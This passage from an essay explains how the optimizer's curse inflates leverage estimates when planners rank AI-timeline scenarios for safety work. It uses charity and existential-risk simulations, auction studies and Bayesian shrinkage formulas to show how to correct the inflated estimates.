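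Both ideas predict that the winner will look worse on a second inspection. titotal expects the top charities to drop as evaluators scrutinise them and find errors. If a second estimate of the winning scenario has errors independent of the first, it is unbiased, because nobody selected the scenario for being high on that estimate. Averaging the two estimates would remove only half of the bias, so the planner would have to discard the first to remove all of it. Independent errors are hard to achieve when estimating leverage, because a second person who starts from the first person's model, or who has read the same essays on timelines, will repeat some of the same errors.

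### Comparing only a few scenarios

The curse is smaller when planners compare only a few scenarios, as they often do. Forethought's note compared three, and many arguments about timelines involve only an early world and a late one. But even with two equal scenarios and guesses off by a factor of three, the winner typically looks 1.9 times as good as it is. An error of that size could be enough to reverse a decision, since the researcher in the first constructed example gave the early world a true multiplier of 3 and would have switched to it at anything above 4.

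A planner may also consider many more scenarios than the final plan includes. Suppose a planner combines three arrival dates, two countries that might lead and two speeds of progress, then writes up the two of the twelve resulting scenarios that seem to matter most. If all twelve have equal leverage and independent errors, the relevant overestimate is the one for twelve options, not two. That is 1.63 error spreads, or a factor of about 6 when guesses are off by a factor of three. The ten discarded scenarios are a reason to trust the highest estimate less, but readers of the plan don't know about them. The same problem arises when someone calculates one scenario's leverage in several ways and keeps the highest result.

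Informal thinking has the same problem. titotal points out that people who go by gut feeling are still ranking options, and that gut feelings probably contain larger errors than calculations. A planner who thinks through a dozen futures and favors the one that seems to offer the most leverage is making the same kind of selection as someone who compares estimates in a spreadsheet.

A planner who never compares scenarios can still pick up this bias from other people's estimates. Suppose ten researchers separately estimate the leverage of the same early scenario, and the one with the highest figure decides to work on it and writes the essay that everyone reads. If their errors are independent, the published figure is on average 1.54 error spreads too high, which is a factor of 5.4 when one spread is the usual factor of three. This is the auction version of the curse, in which many people estimate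 the same thing.

It is uncertain how far this answer goes, because no one seems to have counted how many scenarios planners consider and drop, or how often the most enthusiastic estimate becomes the published one. The answer also applies only if scenarios are selected for leverage. If a community talks about a scenario because it is probable or makes a good story, its leverage estimate need not be too high. Estimates for a dozen variations on one future are also not independent, since someone who overestimates leverage in one will probably overestimate it in the rest. When errors are shared in this way, the number of scenarios matters less than the table suggests.

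### Errors that scenarios share

The 2006 paper illustrates the effect of shared errors with two options of equal value. An analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by a fixed amount, and picks the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen option's error averages zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, and the analyst always picks that option.

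The blogger behind the charity simulation later tested this with 30 charities and larger errors, with a spread of 200 lives instead of 50. Each charity's error was a weighted average of a "global" error shared by all the charities and a "local" error of its own. As the global error gained weight, the overestimate of the top-ranked charity shrank and its real effect increased. When the global error had all the weight, every estimate was off by the same amount, so the ranking was exactly right and the curse disappeared, though the estimates could still be badly wrong. The blogger considered fully shared errors unlikely and could not say how much errors overlap in real charity evaluations.

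Part of the improvement in the simulation comes from taking a weighted average. Two independent errors partly cancel when someone averages them, so at equal weights the total error spread is only 71% of what it was at the start. Holding the total spread fixed isolates the effect of sharing. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the overestimate for equal options shrinks by a factor of

√(1 − ρ)

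because only the unshared part of the errors can change the order. With five equal scenarios and guesses off by a factor of three, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the overestimate from 3.6 times to 2.5 times. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 1.5 times. The twelve variations in the earlier example, at a correlation of 0.8, would produce an overestimate of 2.2 times instead of 6. That is between the figures for two and three independent scenarios.

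Shared errors are therefore a strong objection when the scenarios are only a few years apart, but a weaker one when they are as far apart as 2027 and 2045, because those estimates rest on different assumptions.

Sharing an assumption can make the curse worse. Suppose a planner's leverage estimates depend on how much the AI safety field will grow. Overestimating growth raises the apparent value of recruiting people now for a late scenario. It may also lower the apparent value of direct work on that scenario, because the extra researchers would do it anyway. If the planner is choosing between the two, the same mistake pushes their estimates apart. When two options are equally good and each guess is off by a factor of three, the higher estimate is too high by a factor of 1.9 if the errors are independent and 2.4 if they are perfectly opposite. So a planner needs to know both whether the estimates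 share an assumption and which way it moves each of them.

An error shared fully by all the scenario estimates can also distort comparisons with other causes. If someone overestimates the value of all AI safety work threefold, the ranking of scenarios stays the same, but AI safety will look three times as good as it should compared with any cause whose estimate doesn't contain the same error.

### Deliberate pessimism

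An early auction experiment suggests that a planner can't avoid the curse just by making every estimate moderately low. As Kagel recounts, business students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, with each jar worth $8. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. A few wildly inflated bids contributed to this result, as one would expect when the highest bid wins.

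The charity simulation had 30 charities, a true spread of 100 lives and an error spread of 200. For the top estimate to be correct on average, the evaluator's estimates had to be biased downward by about 350 lives per million dollars, though even the best charity saved only about 200. An evaluator that pessimistic would underestimate any given charity about 95% of the time.

For the five equal scenarios, the equivalent is to divide every leverage estimate by 3.6. About 88% of the individual estimates would then be too low, and the highest would be right on average on a log scale. This would help someone deciding whether to work on AI risk at all, but not someone dividing effort between scenarios, because dividing every estimate by the same number leaves the leverage multipliers and leverage-weighted shares unchanged. To change those, a correction has to lower the highest estimates by a larger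 factor than the rest.

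## Why the least understood scenarios tend to rank first

Most of the calculations so far assume that a planner's guesses are equally rough for every scenario. But planners understand some scenarios much better than others. For example, 2045 is harder to picture than next year. Even when all the scenarios have equal leverage, the ones with the roughest guesses tend to rank first.

In a constructed example, three scenarios have equal leverage, and the planner's errors in estimating it are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. The estimates for two scenarios are typically off by a factor of two, and the estimate for the third by a factor of four. The third scenario has a 40% chance of ranking first, compared with 30% for each of the others. It is just as likely to rank last, but the planner prioritizes the scenarios that rank highest, and so acts on overestimates and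 ignores underestimates.

An estimate has to be high to rank first, and rough guesses are much more likely to be extremely high. A guess that is typically off by a factor of two has a 2.3% chance of being more than four times too high. A guess that is typically off by a factor of four has a 16% chance, which is seven times as large. The rougher guess is about 700 times as likely as the other to be more than sixteen times too high.

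A longer list of scenarios favours rough guesses more, because an estimate has to be higher to come first. If the scenarios are actually equal, a rough guess comes first 62% of the time with two careful and two rough guesses, 78% with five of each, and 89% with ten of each. With only one of each, both are equally likely to come first, but a careful guess that does so is typically 1.3 times the true value, and a rough guess 2.7 times.

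Rough guesses can even push worse scenarios to the top. Suppose well-understood scenarios have a true leverage of 2 and poorly understood ones a true leverage of 1, with the same typical errors as before. A poorly understood scenario is then three times as likely as a well-understood one to get an estimate above 8, and 17 times as likely to get one above 16. A planner who responds to such a result by inventing more variations on the poorly understood scenario makes the problem worse by adding more rough guesses to the list.

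*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a similar result from the organisation theorist James March's 1991 model of competing firms. Firms in the model differ both in their average results and in how much their results vary around that average. As the number of competitors grows, a high average matters less for coming first. Among very many firms, the winner is probably the one with the most variable results.

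### Careful and rough estimates of charities

titotal tested the effect of unequal uncertainty in a second version of the charity simulation, published in February 2026. The real effects of the 30 charities again had a spread of 100 lives saved per million dollars. For 15 "grounded" charities the estimation errors had a spread of 50, and for 15 "speculative" ones they had a spread of 200. The speculative charities were no better or worse on average, only harder to evaluate.

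A speculative charity had the highest estimate in 93% of ten thousand runs. An evaluator who always funded the charity with the highest estimate chose wrongly about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative charities and funding the grounded charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives.

A short calculation explains the result. If the true values have a spread of τ and the errors a spread of σ, the estimates have a spread of √(τ² + σ²). When both follow bell curves and the average charity has no effect, the fraction of a high estimate that is real averages

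τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The highest of 15 estimates is on average 1.74 spreads above the mean, which gives these figures in lives per million dollars:

| | Grounded | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the estimates | 112 | 224 |
| Average top estimate | 194 | 388 |
| Fraction that is real | 80% | 20% |
| Average real effect of the top charity | 155 | 78 |

The top speculative charity has twice the estimated value of the top grounded one but half the real value. This is because the top estimate is proportional to √(τ² + σ²), while its real value is proportional to τ²/√(τ² + σ²). If τ stays the same, extra noise that doubles the winner's estimated value also halves its real value. *The optimizer's curse* distinguishes an over-optimistic estimate from a bad decision, but an evaluator who picks the speculative charity here ends up with both.

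Real estimates have many different levels of error, not just two. In a follow-up experiment, the same blogger gave each of 30 charities a different error spread, rising in even steps from 1 to 200. Charities with larger error spreads ranked first disproportionately often. In the median run, the top charity appeared to save 321 lives per million dollars but really saved 111. If all 30 had an error spread of 100, about the average in that experiment, the formula above gives a real effect of about 144 for the top charity. Some of the loss therefore comes from the differences between the error spreads, in addition to their average size.

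The fraction of a high estimate that is real depends only on the ratio of σ to τ, so a large error spread alone does not discredit an estimate. As titotal points out, if one group of charities is twice as uncertain as another but its real effects are also twice as spread out, evaluators should discount both groups equally. If the real effects of the speculative charities had a spread of 400 instead of 100, 80% of a high estimate would be real, as it is for the grounded ones, and the top speculative charity would be four times as good as the top grounded one. At a spread of about 150, the two top charities would be equally good. When every option has the same ratio and the same average, the original ranking is the best available, however noisy the estimates are.

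### When a higher estimate is a worse sign

An evaluator who can't tell which estimates are speculative has a further problem, because a very high estimate is itself evidence that the estimate is rough. Suppose the two kinds of charity in the simulation are now mixed together without labels. A charity with an estimate of 220 lives actually saves about 86 on average, but one with an estimate of 350 saves only about 80. The higher estimate suggests a better charity, but it also makes it much more likely that the charity is speculative, and in this range the second effect is stronger. Above about 350, the average number of lives actually saved rises again, because nearly all estimates that high are speculative and a higher estimate barely changes the odds that the charity is speculative.

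In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a model with the same pattern. As Liu and Tsay explain it, each person's success depends on merit and on how strongly early luck builds on itself, for instance through word of mouth. If this feedback varies more between people than merit does, the most successful are mainly those with the strongest feedback, and the runners-up have more merit on average than the winners.

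Data on pop music fit the model. Among 8,297 acts in the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008, those that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak no higher than 40th to 45th. The acts with the best predicted next single were those that had peaked between 22nd and 30th. As with estimates of leverage, an extreme result can reflect the variability of the process more than quality. But a hit record is a real success, unlike an overestimate of leverage, so the data can't show how often variability misleads planners.

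*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows how much the shape of the errors matters. In its simulation, 50 firms each have either high skill (1) or low skill (0), with equal probability. A firm's performance is its skill plus its luck, which stays fixed. In each period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. When luck follows a bell curve with a spread of 1, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. When luck follows a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common, the share rises at first and then falls back towards 50%.

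Under the long-tailed distribution of luck in this model, a firm with a performance of 1.6 has a 72% chance of being skilled, the highest chance any result can give. At a performance of 10 the chance is only 55%, because the luck of 10 that an unskilled firm would need is almost as common as the luck of 9 that a skilled firm would need. If luck followed a bell curve, a performance of 10 would make skill practically certain.

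This matters for leverage because the errors in a mixture of careful and rough guesses have long tails, even if each guess's error follows a bell curve. The distribution in the simulation is equivalent to a mixture of bell curves with different spreads. A planner who doesn't know how rough each guess is should therefore be especially suspicious of a leverage figure far above all the others.

Fresh evidence about a scenario's leverage helps. When Denrell and colleagues drew new luck for each firm in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with long tails. But a planner who rereads the same argument keeps the same error, as in the version where each firm's luck is fixed.

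### A model of threats to humanity

In June 2026 the blogger behind the charity simulations applied the same reasoning to rankings of existential threats. In this model, an imaginary evaluator estimates the probability that each of 100 threats will cause human extinction, then picks the threat with the highest estimate. The resulting overestimates were far larger than those in the charity simulations.

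The model draws the true probabilities from a power law, a distribution in which a few values are far larger than the rest. The smallest true probability is one in ten million, and for every tenfold increase in probability, a tenth as many threats are at least that likely. The blogger chose this shape because earthquakes, wars, floods and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws over part of their range. The evaluator's error multiplies or divides each true probability by a random factor, which is at most 100 about 68% of the time. The blogger based that spread on how widely forecasters disagree in surveys about extinction. The model caps estimates at 100%.

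Over several thousand runs, the estimated probability of the top-ranked threat was too high by a median factor of about 60,000. The threat typically appeared to have about a 1% chance of causing extinction when the true chance was nearer one in a million. In one run, its estimated probability was 6.64% and its true probability was 0.00002%.

The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the assumptions:

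| Version of the model | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 100 threats, errors typically a factor of 100 | About 60,000 times |
| 10 threats | About 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | About a million times |
| 100 threats, with every estimate biased 1,000-fold downward | About ten times or more |
| More unequal true risks and errors typically a factor of 30 | More than 100 times |

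In another version of the model, the estimates for 50 grounded threats were typically off by a factor of 10, and those for 50 speculative threats by a factor of 100. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. The blogger compared this with Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the existential risk from AI at about 100 times that from nuclear war. The blogger argued that if Ord thinks the AI figure is much less certain, he could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the larger risk. The comparison is loose, because the factor of 175 compares the top threats from two lists of 50 and depends on the model's assumptions about both lists.

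The headline result arises mostly because the errors vary much more than the true risks. With this power law, true risks typically differ by a factor of 2.7, while errors are typically a factor of 100, so the errors are 4.6 times as spread out on a logarithmic scale. If all 100 threats were exactly equal, the table for equal options in the previous section would give an average overestimate of 2.51 times the error spread, or a factor of about 100,000. The model's figure of 60,000 is close to this because the model assumes that the threats differ little compared with the errors.

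One reader objected that the choice of parameters fully explained the outcome, because the true risks in the run the blogger presented differed by a factor of only about 100 while the estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. The blogger replied with the version in the table's last row. In one run of it, the most dangerous threat was ten million times as dangerous as the least dangerous one, and the evaluator still overestimated the threat it ranked first about 10,000-fold. So a large overestimate persisted under considerably different assumptions, but this doesn't show which assumptions are right. The blogger says the argument is most likely to fail in assuming a power law. The evidence for that law comes from comparing small earthquakes with large ones, whereas the model compares entirely different kinds of threat.

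The starting assumptions also nearly rule out a serious threat. With a minimum probability of one in ten million, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is about one in a thousand. Another reader made this objection and added that the model gives the evaluator no way to learn from evidence. The blogger chose the minimum so that the top estimates would resemble published ones, and changing it has almost no effect on the size of the overestimate. But because the model assumes that nearly all threats are tiny, it can't be evidence that real ones are.

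The blogger acknowledged that treating the errors as independent probably makes the curse look worse than it is. Among 100 equal threats, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would reduce the overestimate from a factor of about 100,000 to about 3,500, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to about 40. Estimates for threats as different as asteroids and engineered diseases may share few errors, but one person's general pessimism about humanity would affect all of that person's estimates.

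The simulated evaluator also reports every figure as calculated, without checking whether it is plausible. A real researcher who calculated a 7% chance of extinction from an obscure threat would probably look for a mistake before publishing. The blogger found no threat evaluators who formally reduce extreme estimates to account for a lack of evidence. Some may do so informally, but the blogger doubts that they adjust by the right amount.

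Another objection is that the model usually produces a different winner each time it runs, while AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases come near the top of most real lists. The blogger attributes this to early researchers who overestimated some threats and passed the error on to a closely connected community. The reader who complained about the missing serious threats thinks this unlikely, because people from separate intellectual backgrounds came to worry about AI, often before anyone ranked threats numerically. If they reasoned independently, their agreement is evidence against a single chance error, but how independent their reasoning was is a historical question that a simulation can't answer.

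Nobody can check the model directly, because there are no past human extinctions to compare it with. The blogger suggests asking a research group to rank risks in an area where the true probabilities are known, then measuring how far off their estimate for the top-ranked risk is. That would test how people rank uncertain things in general, but their errors about extinction could be larger or smaller.

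### From threats to leverage

Estimates of scenario leverage have the features that produce the effect, since their errors multiply and planners know more about some scenarios than others. But the factor of 60,000 doesn't apply here. Someone can overestimate a threat with a true probability of one in a million by a factor of a million. The slope of the logistic curve can never exceed 0.25, so even in a world with a 1% chance of success, a planner can overestimate it by at most a factor of 25.

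This limit applies to only one part of a leverage estimate. Guesses about how much progress a year of work produces, or about the value of the future, can add to the error. A leverage multiplier also has no upper limit, because the leverage of the reference scenario can be close to zero. Still, planners compare a handful of scenarios more often than a hundred, and the scenarios share many assumptions. With five equal scenarios and independent guesses off by a factor of four, the earlier table gives an overestimate of 5 times. With twelve scenarios, the overestimate would be about 10 times.

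Unequal uncertainty can still matter at this scale, but it doesn't always favour the same scenarios. Greenblatt argues that early scenarios are easier to target because the world will have changed less, which suggests that late ones have rougher estimates and are more likely to be wrongly ranked first or last. Taylor and MacAskill both put 2045 last in Forethought's figures for the value of a future without takeover. But estimates for an early scenario can be rougher when its chance of success is close to zero, because small mistakes distort leverage most there.

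A poor understanding of a scenario can also inflate its leverage estimate even without selection, because using a single best guess for the chance of success overstates the expected slope, and the overstatement grows as the guess becomes less certain. It is less clear whether weak evidence generally leads to overestimates. One reader of titotal's charity post suggested that it does, because effects often shrink when better studies replace poor ones. Others replied with comparisons from medicine and development economics that found little average difference between randomised trials and well-conducted observational studies. Nobody has an equivalent comparison for leverage, where even the better estimates involve guesswork.

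Another reader of titotal's post argued that the curse matters much less than other problems because causes differ so much in their real impact. This argument for a large τ would be a good one if the real differences were large compared with the errors. When the blogger gave charities' real effects very long tails, so that the best charity was far ahead of the second best, the overestimate almost disappeared. For leverage, though, a planner needs to know how much the poorly understood scenarios really differ from one another.

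In a constructed example, a planner estimates that a near scenario has 4 times the typical leverage and a distant one has 16 times. The true leverage of near scenarios typically varies by a factor of two, and the planner's estimates of it are also off by a factor of two. The ratio of error spread to true spread is 1, so the estimate is halved on the logarithmic scale, which gives an expected multiplier of 4^0.5 = 2. Estimates for distant scenarios are off by a factor of four. If their true leverage also varies by a factor of four, the ratio is again 1, the expected multiplier is 16^0.5 = 4, and the distant scenario rightly ranks first. If it varies by only a factor of two, the ratio is 2, the estimate shrinks to a fifth on the logarithmic scale, and the expected multiplier is 16^0.2 ≈ 1.7, which ranks the distant scenario below the near one.

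## How shrinkage corrects a leverage estimate

In the last example, a correction reduced the distant scenario's multiplier from 16 to 1.7. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It moves an estimate towards the prior, and it moves noisier estimates further. Smith and Winkler proposed it in 2006 as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* that he and two colleagues independently published a similar analysis a year later.

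Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, brought the idea to AI risk in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). He imagines Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, hearing a complex argument that work on AI risk has astronomical expected value. Muehlhauser thinks some scepticism is justified even if the analysis is unbiased, and calls the solution "rather straightforward". The formula is short, but it works only if the planner puts the right numbers into it.

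### The formula

Let μ be a scenario's true value and V the estimate of it. Let m be the prior mean, the value the planner would have expected without making the estimate. Suppose that true values follow a bell curve around m with spread τ, and estimates follow one around the true value with spread σ.

A candidate value of μ is plausible if such values are common and if it would often produce an estimate like V. Bayes' rule multiplies the two considerations, so the probability of each μ is proportional to

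exp( −½ [ (μ − m)²/τ² + (V − μ)²/σ² ] )

This is another bell curve, and its mean is at its peak, where the sum in square brackets is smallest. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives the corrected value:

corrected value = w × V + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The shrinkage weight, w, is the share of the corrected value that comes from the estimate. If errors are as large as the real differences between scenarios, w is 0.5 and the corrected value lies halfway between the estimate and the prior mean. If errors are twice as large, w is 0.2. The remaining uncertainty has a spread of τ√(1 − w).

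### Why the disappointment disappears

Choosing the option with the highest corrected value brings no disappointment on average, provided that the prior and both spreads are right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. The planner's estimates determine the corrected values, and so the choice. The corrected value of the chosen option is, by definition, the average true value of that option given those estimates. The average disappointment is therefore zero for every set of estimates, and so zero overall.

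This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which unbiased estimates led to disappointment. An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average for a fixed true value. But the planner knows the estimate and not the true value, so they need the average true value for a fixed estimate. The corrected value is this average, and an estimate can be unbiased without equalling it.

The same essay proves that the corrected values also lead to better choices. An option's corrected value is its average true value given the estimates, so no other rule can do better on average than picking the option with the highest corrected value.

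When the prior is very wide, the weight on the estimate is close to 1 and shrinkage hardly changes it. The proof that shrinkage removes expected disappointment still holds, because if true values really are that spread out, the best option is usually far ahead and errors rarely change which option ranks first. A planner who assumes a wide spread when the real one is narrow should still expect to be disappointed.

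For example, suppose that real leverage typically varies by a factor of two and guesses are off by a factor of three. With five scenarios, the highest raw estimate is typically 2.9 times the real value. If a planner corrects it on the mistaken assumption that real leverage varies by a factor of four, the corrected estimate is still 1.6 times the real value. If the planner instead assumes a factor of 1.5, the corrected estimate is about 22% too low.

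### The corrected charity model

titotal applied the formula to the simulation of grounded and speculative charities, using a prior mean of zero lives saved. The weights are 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, the same as the fractions of a high estimate that were real. An estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a grounded charity but only 50 for a speculative one, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally.

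With the correction, a grounded charity ranked first 90% of the time instead of 7%, and the evaluator chose correctly in 75% of runs instead of about 30%. The evaluator was also as likely to underestimate the winner as to overestimate it. Funding the winner after correction saved more lives on average than always funding the top grounded charity, though only a few more by the formulas above, because a speculative charity is seldom the best option.

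In a simulation, the evaluator knows the true spreads, but with real data they have to be estimated. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on real data from 167 online experiments that Meta had later repeated on new samples, and checked how well each method predicted the repeat. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% compared with the raw results, but it lowered the estimates for the most successful experiments too much, because real effects were extreme more often than they would be under a bell curve. A modified version that shrinks extreme results less reduced the error by 21%.

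Shrinking extreme estimates less would be risky for leverage. A company can calculate the sampling error in an online experiment, so a result many times larger than that error is probably mostly real. Nobody can calculate the error in a leverage guess. If those errors have long tails, as in the simulation by Denrell and colleagues, an extreme figure is a reason to suspect a mistake, so it should not be shrunk less.

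### Shrinking a multiplier

Leverage errors multiply, so the formula applies to logarithms. A derivation on GiveWell's blog does this for the cost-effectiveness of charities. It treats the measured value as the true value times a random error, takes the logarithm of both sides to turn the product into a sum, and then uses Bayes' rule as above. For a leverage estimate V and a prior median m, the result is

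ln(corrected median) = w × ln V + (1 − w) × ln m

If the multiplier compares a scenario with a typical one, m is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the corrected median is V to the power w.

Suppose a planner estimates that a scenario has 10 times the typical leverage, and that real leverage typically varies by a factor of three, so τ is ln 3. If the estimate is also typically off by a factor of three, w is 0.5 and the corrected median is √10 ≈ 3.2. If the typical error is instead a factor of ten, w falls to 0.19 and the corrected median falls to 1.5. The table adds two intermediate cases and the limit in which the estimate carries no information.

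| Estimate of 10 typically off by | Weight, w | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 0.72 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| A factor of 3 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| A factor of 4 | 0.39 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| A factor of 10 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| No information | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Shrinkage reduces large estimates much more than small ones. At a weight of 0.5, an estimate of 100 becomes 10, while an estimate of 2 becomes 1.4. Estimates below 1 increase, so a scenario that seems to have a quarter of the typical leverage ends up with half.

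### Mean and median

The true multiplier is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is higher than the median because multiplying a number by a given factor changes it more than dividing by that factor does. When w is 0.5 in the example, the median is 3.2 and the remaining uncertainty is a factor of about 2.2 in either direction, so typical low and high values are 1.5 and 6.9. The average of those two values is 4.2, and the mean of the whole distribution is 4.3.

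An expected-value calculation uses the mean. If a year of work is equally likely to be worth 1.5 units or 6.9, its expected value is 4.2 units. Using the median instead can change which scenario ranks first. The researcher in the first constructed example needed a multiplier above 4 to prefer the early world. If she treats the later world's leverage as known, she would choose the later world using the corrected median of 3.2, but the early world using the corrected mean of 4.3.

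There is a simple formula for the mean. Let M be the prior mean, which is e^(τ²/2) when the prior median is 1. Then

corrected mean = V^w × M^(1−w)

When τ is ln 3, M is about 1.8, so the corrected mean of 2.5 for the roughest guess in the table is only about 1.4 times what the planner would expect for a scenario nobody had studied.

The multipliers of 2 and 1.7 for the near and distant scenarios in the earlier example were medians. Their means are 2.3 and 2.1, so the near scenario still ranks first, but narrowly. Using means instead of medians favors poorly understood scenarios, because their estimates retain more of the prior's uncertainty, including the chance of very high leverage. If two scenarios have the same remaining uncertainty, the ratio of their means equals the ratio of their medians, so the planner can compare them using either.

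The mean also depends heavily on the upper tail of the prior. If someone thinks that real leverage typically varies by a factor of ten, M is 14, so an unstudied scenario has an expected multiplier of 14. That figure comes from rare cases with multipliers in the hundreds. The slope of the logistic curve cannot exceed 0.25, so the real tail may well be shorter than the bell curve implies and the real mean lower.

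Averaging a ratio can also mislead. Suppose two scenarios each have a median leverage of 1, with independent uncertainties of a factor of three. The ratio of their leverages averages 3.3 whichever scenario is the numerator, so each seems more than three times as important as the other, although their expected leverage is equal. Planners can avoid this by averaging each scenario's leverage separately and then dividing the averages.

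The two averages are easy to confuse. GiveWell's derivation describes the random error as having a mean of one but gives its logarithm an average of zero, which makes the error's median one. With σ at ln 3, its mean would be 1.8. Guesses that were unbiased in plain units would usually fall below the true value, so their corrected figures should be somewhat higher than those in the table.

### Whether selection needs its own correction

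The shrinkage formula doesn't include the number of scenarios, even though the overestimate grows with that number. Suppose real leverage and errors both vary by a factor of three. The highest of five estimates is then typically 6.1, and that scenario's real multiplier is about 2.5. With ten scenarios, the highest estimate is typically 10.9 and the real multiplier about 3.3. Taking the square root of the highest estimate gives the real multiplier in both cases, because comparing more scenarios raises the highest estimate, and higher estimates shrink more.

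The statistician Philip Dawid made the general point in 1994 that a Bayesian's conclusion is the same whether the question was chosen in advance or after seeing the results, because the conclusion already takes all the data into account. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrated this with simulated drug trials, with ten drugs per run and w set to 0.2. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest result in another 500. For a given result, the average true effect was nearly the same either way, at 0.19 and 0.20 of the result.

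*Meta-analysis with a single study* reports a similar pattern when results are selected for statistical significance. Among significant results in simulated trials, raw estimates overstated the size of the effect by 0.21 on average, while Bayesian estimates understated it by 0.01.

In *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) argues that this immunity depends on an unusually well-informed prior. He explains that knowing the exact bell curve that true effects follow is like having already seen the true effects of thousands of drugs. Nine more noisy results add almost nothing to that. Planners know far less about AI scenarios, so the estimates for the other scenarios should affect what they believe about the winner.

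To show how, Senn's earlier paper supposes that the ten drugs belong to one chemical family whose average effect is unknown. If nine perform poorly, the family is probably weak, and the tenth is more likely to have been lucky. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) calculates exactly how much this matters. In one of its examples, the winning drug has a result of 3.25. The simple formula shrinks this to 0.65, but the average true effect of a drug that wins with that result is only 0.40.

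Dawid's argument still holds in this example. Lu and Deng point out that someone who uses all ten results gains nothing from also being told which was highest. The simple formula shrinks the winner too little here because it uses only the winner's result. If the drugs shared errors instead of true effects, it would shrink the winner too much, and if they shared both to the same degree, it would be exactly right.

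A comparison of two scenarios' leverage should leave shared parts out of both the spread of errors and the spread of real leverage, because anything that raises both scenarios by the same factor cancels in their ratio. Suppose one scenario seems to have 10 times another's leverage, and errors and real leverage both vary by a factor of three. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9 and the real values are independent, w is 0.91 and the corrected median ratio is 8.1. If the real values also have a correlation of 0.9, w is 0.5 and the median is 3.2, the same as with no correlation in either. A planner who accounts for the shared errors but not the shared real leverage will therefore correct too little.

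### Several estimates of one scenario

Dawid's argument doesn't apply to a reader who sees only the highest of several estimates of the same thing. Senn gives the example of taking 200 measurements of one treatment, splitting them into ten groups and reporting the group with the highest average. A Bayesian who knows the group was chosen this way has to allow for the selection. Mudd and colleagues make the same distinction for online experiments. Ordinary shrinkage is enough if a company tests many different changes and launches the successful ones, but the company needs a further correction if it tests one change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests.

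Suppose ten researchers independently estimate the same leverage multiplier, and the most enthusiastic one writes an essay putting it at 10. Suppose also that true multipliers and estimation errors both have a spread of ln 3 on a log scale. A reader who knows nothing about the other nine researchers would shrink the estimate to 3.2. If the reader knows that it was the highest of the ten, the typical true multiplier is only about 1.6.

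The problem remains even if each researcher shrinks their estimate correctly. In the same setting, the highest of the ten corrected figures is still 2.3 times too high on average, measured on the logarithmic scale. Each figure was right given what that researcher knew, but the highest one doesn't take into account the nine lower estimates. One reader of Muehlhauser's essay asked whether its point was merely that unbiased estimates shouldn't be treated as Bayesian ones. Another replied that separate Bayesian estimates would have the same problem if each left out information that should be common to all of them.

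A related dispute is whether a plan to stop investigating once a result looks good enough should affect the conclusion. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation of an adaptive design* (Kristensen and Parner, 2025) considers two investigators who end up with identical data, although one would have stopped early after a high result. The usual Bayesian view is that both should draw the same conclusion. The paper shows that this depends on the prior, in particular on whether the stopping threshold is related to the true effect.

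Dawid warned, in a comment prompted by Senn's 2013 post, that selecting the best result can greatly increase how much the prior matters. For example, if estimated multipliers are off by a factor of three, changing the assumed spread of the true values from a factor of two to a factor of four raises the shrunken value of an estimate of 1.5 from 1.1 to 1.3, but raises that of an estimate of 10 from 1.9 to 4.1. A mistaken prior therefore does the most harm to the highest estimates, which are the ones planners mainly act on.

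### Correcting twice

Shrinking a figure that its author has already shrunk is also a mistake. Suppose a planner calculates a multiplier of 10, shrinks it to 3.2 with a weight of 0.5, and publishes only the second number. A reader who mistakes 3.2 for a raw estimate and applies the same weight again gets 1.8, which would be right only if the spread of the original error had been 1.7 times as large.

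An estimate that has already been partly corrected is harder to adjust. Much of the evidence that deworming programmes raise incomes comes from follow-ups to one experiment with surprisingly large results, so GiveWell multiplies the estimated effect by 0.13. titotal warns against also applying a full correction for the optimizer's curse, because the 0.13 already allows for lucky trial results, which are one cause of the curse. But other errors, such as wrong assumptions in the cost model, may remain.

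Correcting in two steps is fine if each step deals with a different error. Suppose an estimate of 10 contains two independent errors, each typically a factor of three, and true values also vary by a factor of three. Shrinking once for both errors uses a weight of 1/3 and gives 2.2. Correcting for the first error alone uses a weight of 2/3 and gives 4.6, and then correcting for the second uses a weight of 1/2 and again gives 2.2. If the second step instead corrected for both errors, it would correct for the first error twice and give 1.7.

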